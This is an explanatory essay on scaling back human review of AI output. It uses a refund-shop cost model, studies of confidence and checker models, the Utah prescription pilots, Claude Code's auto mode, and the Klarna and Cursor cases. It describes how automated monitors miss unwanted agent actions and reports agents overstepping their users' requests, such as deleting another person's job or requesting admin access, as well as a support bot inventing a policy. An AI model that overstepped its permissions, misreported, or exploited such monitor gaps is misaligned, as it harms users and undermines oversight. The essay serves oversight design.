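In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the program answers only when P is above 0.8. It treats a P of 0.88 the same as a P of 0.96, because the decision to answer depends only on whether P is above the threshold.

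Chow's rule is essentially Deming's inspection rule applied to one item at a time. It assumes that the person is always right, but the shop can allow for missed errors by using its break-even rate as the threshold. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, an employee should read any draft with more than a 4.4 percent chance of being wrong, and the assistant should send the rest. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives such thresholds from the cost of review and the expert's error rate.

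### A flag in the refund inbox

Suppose the shop has a flag that marks 20 percent of drafts as doubtful, and those drafts contain 70 percent of the errors. At a 5 percent error rate, 350 of the 2,000 flagged drafts are wrong, or 17.5 percent. Of the 8,000 unflagged drafts, 150 are wrong, or 1.9 percent, which is below the break-even rate. Employees who read only the flagged drafts catch 210 of those 350 errors. Catching them saves $3,990, at $19 each, and the reading costs $1,000, so the shop gains about $3,000 a month.

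| What employees read | Drafts read | Wrong replies sent | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | $0 |
| Every draft | 10,000 | 200 | $700 |
| A random fifth | 2,000 | 440 | $140 |
| The flagged fifth | 2,000 | 290 | $2,990 |
| The flagged fifth, for two minutes each | 2,000 | 206 | $3,590 |

The shop benefits from the time saved by flagged review, while customers receive 90 more wrong replies each month than they would under full review. The shop could use some of that time to have employees spend two minutes on each flagged draft instead of one. If the second minute catches 60 percent of the errors missed in the first, the number of wrong replies sent would be almost as low as under full review, with 40 percent of the reading time.

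Flagged review also reduces the risk that reviewers miss errors because they rarely see them, since about one in six flagged drafts is wrong. Reviewers handle fewer good drafts too, so they have fewer to spoil. If they spoil 1 percent of the good drafts they read, the damage is about $330 a month, compared with $1,900 when they read everything.

All of this depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If it marked drafts at random, the flagged fifth would contain only 20 percent of the errors, and reviewing it would gain $140, the same as reviewing a random sample. But the flag doesn't have to be very good, because reviewing the flagged fifth would match full review if it contained 30 percent of the errors.

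The shop can't judge its flag from the flagged drafts alone. If employees find 210 errors there, the total across all drafts could be 300 or 3,000. To estimate the total, someone has to audit a random sample of the unflagged drafts. An audit of 400 would be expected to find about eight errors, which would put the error rate among unflagged drafts between 0.9 and 3.9 percent, below the 4.4 percent at which those drafts would need review. If the flag were useless, the same audit would be expected to find about 20.

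At five minutes a draft, auditing 400 drafts costs about $1,000, which the shop can afford once but not every month. Afterwards it could audit 100 unflagged drafts a month for $250. It would need to continue these audits for as long as it uses the flag, because a flag designed around old kinds of error may miss new ones.

Published tests suggest that flags can work well. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two collections of English sentences translated into formal logic and found that about 42 percent of the translations were wrong. When a language model chose which entries people should review, the larger collection reached 90 percent accuracy after people had reviewed fewer than 20 percent of its entries. Without that guidance, they would have had to review over 76 percent. Reviewing a fifth of the entries could correct at most a fifth of them, so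 much of the improvement must have come from the model's own proposed corrections. The model wrongly flagged only about 3 percent of the correct entries in that collection, compared with 17 percent of good drafts for the refund shop's imagined flag.

### Why confidence scores need checking

The most obvious flag is the assistant's own confidence. The shop could ask the model how likely each draft is to be right and apply Chow's rule to that probability. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) points out that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exact. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimates.

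Language models' estimates of their own accuracy can be far off. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers above 90 and averaged about 98, but it was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave ratings much closer to its true accuracy, though it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

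If the refund assistant gave every draft a confidence score of 98 percent but only 82 percent were right, the shop would send them all unread under Chow's rule. The true error rate of 18 percent would be four times the break-even rate, and full review would have saved the shop about $15,500 a month.

Choosing the most accurate model doesn't ensure that its stated probabilities are reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored how well their stated probabilities matched the results. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random, with probabilities set to its actual chance of being right.

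A model's confidence estimates may be useful for ranking its answers even when they are too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and give a probability for each. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve.

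The shop can use the model's confidence scores to rank drafts without relying on the scores' actual values. It would sort a month's drafts by confidence, divide them into a few bands, and audit a random sample from each. Employees would then review the bands in which more than 4.4 percent of sampled drafts were wrong, even if the confidence scores there were 98 percent.

A single confidence threshold may not suit every kind of email. Fumera and colleagues proved that when probabilities are only estimates, the right set of per-category thresholds does at least as well as a single threshold. An assistant that is overconfident about gift vouchers should therefore need a higher score to send a voucher reply without review than to send a reply about a late parcel. The shop could also flag every voucher email for review without using confidence scores.

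An AI's confidence can also be used to choose between its judgment and a person's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that AI raters judged factual accuracy better than people did. AI assistance improved people's ratings, but they still didn't beat the AI alone. Using the AI's rating when it was confident and a person's when it wasn't worked better than relying on either alone. According to the paper, this requires an AI that is more accurate when it is more confident.

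### A second model as the checker

A second language model can read every draft for much less than $0.50 and flag the ones that may be wrong. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about house extensions, then told a user that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. A checking model that was given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range.

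Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with three checking models, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each model's score was the average of the share of bad statements it flagged and the share of good ones it left alone, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored 57 to 59 percent without the source and 78 to 80 percent with it, so even the worst model with the source did much better than the best one without it. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers made from their theory failed, but these results don't depend on the theory.

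Showing a checker more material doesn't always help. With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, checkers found 98 percent as many errors as with all of it. For news summaries, showing a correct reference summary beside the article undid most of the benefit of showing the article, probably because many different summaries are acceptable. The refund shop should therefore show its checker the order record and the relevant rule, but not an "ideal" reply.

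Letting the assistant rewrite drafts to satisfy the checker can make them worse. In one experiment, a system's answers met 84 percent of their requirements at first. After the system revised them using feedback from a checker that couldn't see the requirements, they met 70 percent. When it was instead told to revise them without any feedback, they met 87 percent.

A checker that sees everything it needs can still make the same mistakes as the assistant. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often this happens. If two models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a refund is due, with error rates p₁ and p₂, the share of cases in which both are wrong is:

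p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between the assistant's errors and the checker's, and it is zero if the errors are independent. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies a month and gets 5 percent of them wrong, while the checker is wrong 10 percent of the time. They would agree on only 50 wrong replies a month if their errors were independent, but on all 500 if the checker made every mistake that the assistant made.

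A checker's accuracy matters more than which company made it. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as its text. With one method of reading internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, the shop's two models would agree on about 285 wrong replies if they came from the same family and about 220 if they did not. A checker from the assistant's own family with a 5 percent error rate would reduce that to about 196. In the experiments, pairing different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and with another method of reading the models it slightly increased them.

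Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement, because Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and those people disagreed on some items.

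Even a different kind of software may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision-making models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors.

The best evidence for using a different model comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the pieces, starting afresh, and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original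 model. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the original model's reviews and excluded one set of them.

Two models can also miss the same error because they rely on the same source. A checker that reads the same out-of-date refund rules as the assistant will approve the assistant's promise of free postage, even if the two models were trained independently.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly shared an error. The shop could ask the models whether a customer is entitled to a refund and, separately, whether the shop may refuse one. But models that consistently give the wrong answer will pass this test, so the shop would still need to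 audit unflagged drafts.

### What the reviewer sees

How a draft is displayed affects what an employee notices in it. The most detailed recent evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI that Microsoft Research published in February 2026. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work through a written log, summaries and screenshots. They found the log long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed the price for children, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, according to the log, the agent had added three items to a food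 order. The participant believed this, although the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks, some of which the agent had got wrong. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The checklist display took longest to use. Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

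For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both the old and new displays, judging four results with each. When they spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But they were about as accurate with both, judging 37 of 48 results correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old. When they missed an error, their average confidence in the result was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

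The check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest improvement or decline in accuracy.

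A refund screen that displayed "within return window ✓" would encourage the same mistake. Showing the delivery date from the order record next to the 30-day rule lets the employee compare them, and takes little extra time to read. Participants in the Microsoft studies also valued seeing what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find, so the screen could show that the assistant found no photo of the damage. The shop should test any new screen with planted errors, because employees may work faster and feel more confident without catching more errors.

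Other kinds of help can make people too skeptical. *Human-AI Complementarity* also tested showing people a debate about the claim they were rating. People who saw the debate accepted fewer wrong AI ratings but rejected more correct ones, and were no more accurate overall.

### Checking long documents

A refund reply contains only a few claims, so an employee can check them all. Summaries of long documents are harder to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers who use AI to summarize depositions, which are transcripts of testimony given under oath before a trial. Its nine transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines.

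A language model lists the separate facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. The lawyer sees the summary beside the transcript and can click a citation to jump to the supporting lines. In one example, a summary mentioned a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient because the cited testimony included the sum but didn't identify the policy as life insurance.

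Listing missing facts is especially useful because readers can't tell from a smooth summary or its citations what was left out. But Farzi and colleagues haven't tested whether lawyers using the prototype catch more errors. They cite earlier work by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. The Microsoft results make it unclear whether greater trust is a benefit. The prototype also uses one Claude model to write the summaries and another to check them, so the two may share weaknesses.

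A reviewer without time to check every claim might check a few and accept the document if they are all correct. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a document that passes such a check deserves to be trusted. Suppose half of all documents are entirely correct and the other half each contain two false claims. A reviewer checks five claims at random. In a bad document with ten claims, the chance that all five are true is:

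(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 22%

Good documents always pass and bad ones pass 22 percent of the time, so a document that passed has a 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82 percent, chance of being good. If each document has 80 claims and a bad one still has only two false claims, a reviewer who checks five claims will pass a bad document 88 percent of the time. A document that passed then has a 53 percent chance of being good, barely more than the 50 percent the reviewer started with. To keep that chance at 80 percent, the reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims, compared with five out of ten in the shorter document.

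Adding true statements to a flawed document therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that the document is accurate. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the calculation by assembling artificial documents from claims known to be true or false. They assumed that the reviewer recognizes every false claim checked. A reviewer who recognizes only 60 percent of them could be 68 percent sure of a ten-claim document that passed, instead of 82 percent.

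The problem is much smaller if the number of errors grows with length. When a fifth of the claims in every bad document were false, trust after a pass fell only from 82 to 76 percent as documents grew from 10 to 80 claims. The calculation also assumes that all claims are equally important and that the ones to check are chosen at random. If the shop's assistant wrote an 80-claim report on the month's complaints, a manager with time for five checks should start with the figures that would change a decision, or ask for a shorter report.

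## Removing review in stages

A shop that reads only flagged drafts already sends most replies unread. It can remove more review in stages, with one written condition for moving to the next stage and another for returning to the previous one. It should write both conditions before it starts, because a manager who has already cut the review staff has a reason to play down a bad month's figures.

### Five steps from copilot to agent

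The conditions below suit the refund inbox. Another office would need different numbers.

| Step | What people do | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen drafts | Employees write every reply; an auditor compares the assistant's drafts with theirs | Reviewing drafts would clearly be cheaper than writing replies | The assistant fails on a whole topic (keep that topic here) |
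| 2. Approval | An employee approves each draft | An audit puts the error rate below 4.4 percent | Employees would save time by writing replies themselves |
| 3. Review afterwards | The assistant sends and pays; an employee reads every reply the same day | Two weeks pass with correct payments and no rise in errors | One payment goes to the wrong person, or one reply discloses an address |
| 4. Sampling | An auditor checks 100 random replies a month | Six months pass without an alarm | Four or more of the 100 are wrong |
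| 5. Alarms | Software watches totals; an auditor still checks a sample every few months | | An alarm goes off and nobody can explain it |

In the first step, wrong drafts can't reach customers, and employees can't defer to drafts they haven't seen. If the auditor doesn't know who wrote which reply, the shop also learns how often its employees are wrong, which it has so far only guessed. The refund shop skipped this step and had employees approve drafts from the start. It can still test a new version of the model this way, hiding its drafts from employees while the old version stays in service.

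Moving past the second step is harder because, even after the shop's audit, the error rate could be as high as 6.4 percent, well above the break-even rate of 4.4 percent. If the true rate is 3 percent, the shop would have to audit about 900 drafts to show that the rate is below 4.4 percent. That would take 75 hours and cost $2,250.

Separating the gift voucher emails takes much less work. The assistant gets about 1 percent of the other replies wrong, and if an audit of 200 of them found two errors, that would put their error rate below 3.6 percent. Voucher replies could then stay at the second step while the rest moved on. Account closures and refunds above a certain sum could stay there permanently.

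The third step, reading every reply after it goes out, is expensive for the losses it prevents. Suppose a wrong reply costs $20, or $8 if an employee corrects it the same day. Each correction saves $12, so the step pays for itself only if more than 6.9 percent of replies are wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, the shop would lose about $2,000 by doing this for two weeks. It would, however, learn things it can't learn from drafts, such as whether the software ever pays a refund twice. Once it knows, it has little reason to stay at this step.

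At the fourth step, the shop needs a limit that rarely raises a false alarm but catches a serious decline. Four wrong replies in a sample of 100 is a reasonable one:

| True error rate | Chance that at least 4 of 100 replies are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 35% |
| 4.4% | 65% |
| 10% | 99% |

A jump to 10 percent would almost certainly set off the alarm in the first month, but a rise to 4.4 percent would have about a one in eight chance of going unnoticed for two months. Checking three or four replies a day, instead of 100 at the end of the month, takes no more time and exposes a repeated mistake sooner.

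Alarms at the fifth step could cover the total refunded each day, the share of requests refused, and the number of customers who write again within a week. These figures take almost no effort to collect, but they mostly reflect what customers complain about, so the shop still needs an occasional audit.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 follows a similar schedule. An app from the company Nolla Health asks adults about their acne, scans their faces and can issue a first prescription without a visit to a doctor. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company describes three stages:

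- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample every month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has escalated.

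Accounts of the schedule differ. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one physician at the first stage, daily reviews at the second and a weekly sample at the third. Before a physician saw the case, a patient would use a wrongly prescribed cream for about a day under daily reviews and for up to a week under weekly reviews.

To reach the next stage, the app needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Because of the minimum periods, the third stage can't begin before the last days of December 2026. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

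Meeting the safety target does not rule out a low rate of serious harm. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and 500 are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 percent, or one patient in 167. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such harm among the first 500. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious adverse event, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

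The agreement target is better at detecting a poor system, because disagreements are more common than serious harm. If the company applied it once, to 100 prescriptions, an app whose prescriptions physicians accept 96 percent of the time would have a 79 percent chance of passing. The chance would fall to 29 percent if physicians accepted 93 percent of prescriptions, and to 6 percent if they accepted 90 percent. Nolla Health says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations in real cases.

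But a physician's agreement with the app doesn't establish that a prescription is right. A physician who sees the app's choice before choosing a treatment may accept it, as most of the physicians in Biro's study accepted wrong replies to patients. Having two physicians review each case independently helps only if they don't both defer to the app. A stronger test would have them choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

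The app's restrictions probably prevent more serious harm than any of these counts. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the app can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne. A bad choice from a short list of creams is unlikely to be disastrous. The remaining errors may be hard to find, though. If the app treated a rash that wasn't acne, the patient might report no side effect, and a 10 percent sample would miss nine such cases in ten.

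The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's output. The state also says it doesn't endorse the product. Law professor Sara Gerke pointed out in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

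An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, suggests how slowly such schedules can move. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then check a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting each class separately makes sense for the same reason that the refund shop should count gift vouchers separately. If 250 renewals in one class contain no errors, that limits the error rate in that class to about 1.2 percent, while 250 renewals spread over ten classes would provide very little evidence about any one of them.

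After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorized every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated its software's disagreements with clinicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

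In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered it the next day. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design itself. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

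Sampling finds a harmful prescription only after the patient has it, which is a serious objection to using it for prescriptions. The objection is less serious for a refund reply, which a second email can correct. Continuous review protects patients only as well as the reviewers catch errors, so a state that wanted to keep it would also need to measure how well they catch them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

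Utah's schedule reduces review as cases accumulate. Anthropic took a different approach with its coding agent, Claude Code, by replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. It calls this arrangement auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would let the agent run almost any command.
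- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the automated check, including commands typed into the operating system, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project.

The check is itself a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

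Auto mode blocks actions that could destroy data, send private information outside the user's own systems, weaken security or affect other people's work. For example, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode would block this because the user never named the job. A similar check might have saved the stranger's place on the gym waiting list.

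The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these because an agent can give a persuasive reason for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed to it. In tests, the check did worse when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands. The refund shop could likewise give its checker the customer's email, the order record and the proposed refund, but not the assistant's explanation for the refund.

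When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is present to approve actions, it stops. This rule moves the agent back to an earlier stage of review within minutes, without a manager having to notice a problem.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

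| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the product usable, since blocking one harmless action in 12 would constantly interrupt the work, but it also lets more unwanted actions through. The sample had only 52 examples, so the true share missed could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, one user's request to "clean up the PR" didn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

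### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually, by type of customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on March 24 as a research preview for teams, and recommended using it in isolated environments where mistakes could do little damage. It became available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organizations and developers who pay by usage still had to turn it on themselves. On October 22, Anthropic said it would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans, and administrators of large organizations would get an email before the change reached them.

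This order gave individuals and smaller teams the new default first, and they could switch it off. Large organizations, where an error would often affect more people, got more time to consider it. From March to August, only people who chose auto mode used it, so its early record came from users whose work probably suited it.

Some early users restricted it further. For *Running auto mode in production*, a piece of Anthropic marketing, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but set it not to approve emails or other messages to people. He said he didn't like Claude acting for him "when I’m communicating with another person". Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own code but checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

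Both are enthusiastic about auto mode but would apparently keep refund replies at the second step. A reply to a customer is harder to take back than an edit to a file, even when little money is involved.

### Auto mode in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 0 meant something easy to reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

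Serious harm (rated 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

The result fits Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if auto mode were no safer.

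Studying only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer than the other when serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 manual sessions in total, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those were longer, the share would be 2.4 percent.

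The grading model might also share a weakness with the automated check. If both mistakenly treat a vague request as consent, the grader would mark as acceptable the same actions that the check had let through. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so readers can't work out how much of the gap might be due to chance.

Longer sessions probably put auto mode at a disadvantage, because they give an agent more opportunities to do damage. Vorwerck reports that Claude runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. To separate these effects, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other, then grade a random sample of all their sessions.

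Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The value of review also depends on how much damage an error would do. Suppose one command in 1,000 on a live system is dangerous and the automated check misses 17 percent of those, so that about one command in 5,900 is dangerous and gets through. If a programmer's check costs $1 per command and catches 60 percent of the dangerous commands that got through, it is worthwhile when such a command would do more than about $9,800 of damage. Deleting a company's customer database could easily cost more than that, but deleting a scratch file would not.

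### Klarna and Cursor

Two companies that let software answer customers directly later had to change course, for different reasons.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and said that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

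Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. The company had given customers a way to reach a person, but the software still handled most conversations. The assistant's early figures on speed and average satisfaction were good, but an average can stay high while a minority of customers with difficult problems get poor answers. A shop at the fifth step should therefore track how many customers ask for a person, and why.

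In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When they asked why, a support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologized and said that a change to login security might have caused the logouts. He also said that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails, though it kept using AI to answer them first.

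Labels tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but they don't make an invented policy less likely. An employee who knew the rules would have stopped the reply. Auditing a sample of the previous month's emails might not have prevented it, because the question was new. The refund shop could send any email on an unfamiliar topic to an employee, and set an alert for a sudden rise in emails about one topic. Such a rise usually means that something has just broken, which is when the assistant's information is most likely to be out of date.

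### Arguments over full autonomy

Some researchers think the removal of review should stop well before agents are fully autonomous. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues describe a scale that runs from a model with no influence over what a program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. They compare the benefits and risks at each level and conclude that risks to people increase as users give up control. An agent that can act across many systems can also turn one mistake into several before anyone notices.

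"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared to take off, and people discovered the mistake by comparing the warning with other systems. The example is a strong argument for human control where one error could be catastrophic, but it doesn't transfer easily to a refund inbox. The paper objects to full autonomy, the last level on its scale. A refund assistant that can only send replies and pay small sums isn't fully autonomous in that sense, even if nobody reads its replies.

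Automated checks avoid the fatigue that can set in when a person reviews 50 prompts, and they can examine every action for a fraction of what a person would cost. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped two actions that a programmer in a hurry could have approved. In one case, an agent requested full administrative control of an account when its user wanted read-only access to billing data. In the other, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a shared computing system, which would have destroyed work in progress.

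But that case compares a good automated check with a tired person, and Anthropic says the check doesn't replace a careful person. People also have to decide what the check should block, and it will miss dangers nobody has described to it. Mitchell's later work on how oversight wears people down also complicates her side of the dispute. If people lose attention and skill while supervising agents, keeping them in the loop offers less protection than the 2025 paper assumes, unless employers also give them time, practice and fewer decisions.

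*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) adds an economic reason to expect less review, whichever side is right. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and data accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

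They divide work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking it. Early products such as chat and short pieces of code succeeded at tasks that are cheap to automate and check, because a user could judge the result in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous. A company that deploys unchecked work on these tasks keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm, which makes deploying it "privately rational".

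Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become expert reviewers, and senior staff record their judgment in data that trains systems to replace them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI may create false confidence.

This model is theoretical, and its broadest predictions are about a whole economy in which agents do most of the work. An unchecked output also isn't necessarily a failure, since at the refund shop's measured error rate, sending the drafts unread can be better for the shop and its customers taken together.

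A shop that ignores its customers' share of the losses from the refund inbox will end review too soon, which is a small version of the problem Catalini and colleagues describe. They propose making companies liable for such harm, as Utah did when it barred Nolla Health from disclaiming liability. If the shop had to cover its customers' losses, it would save money by ending review only when that was also cheaper for everyone combined.
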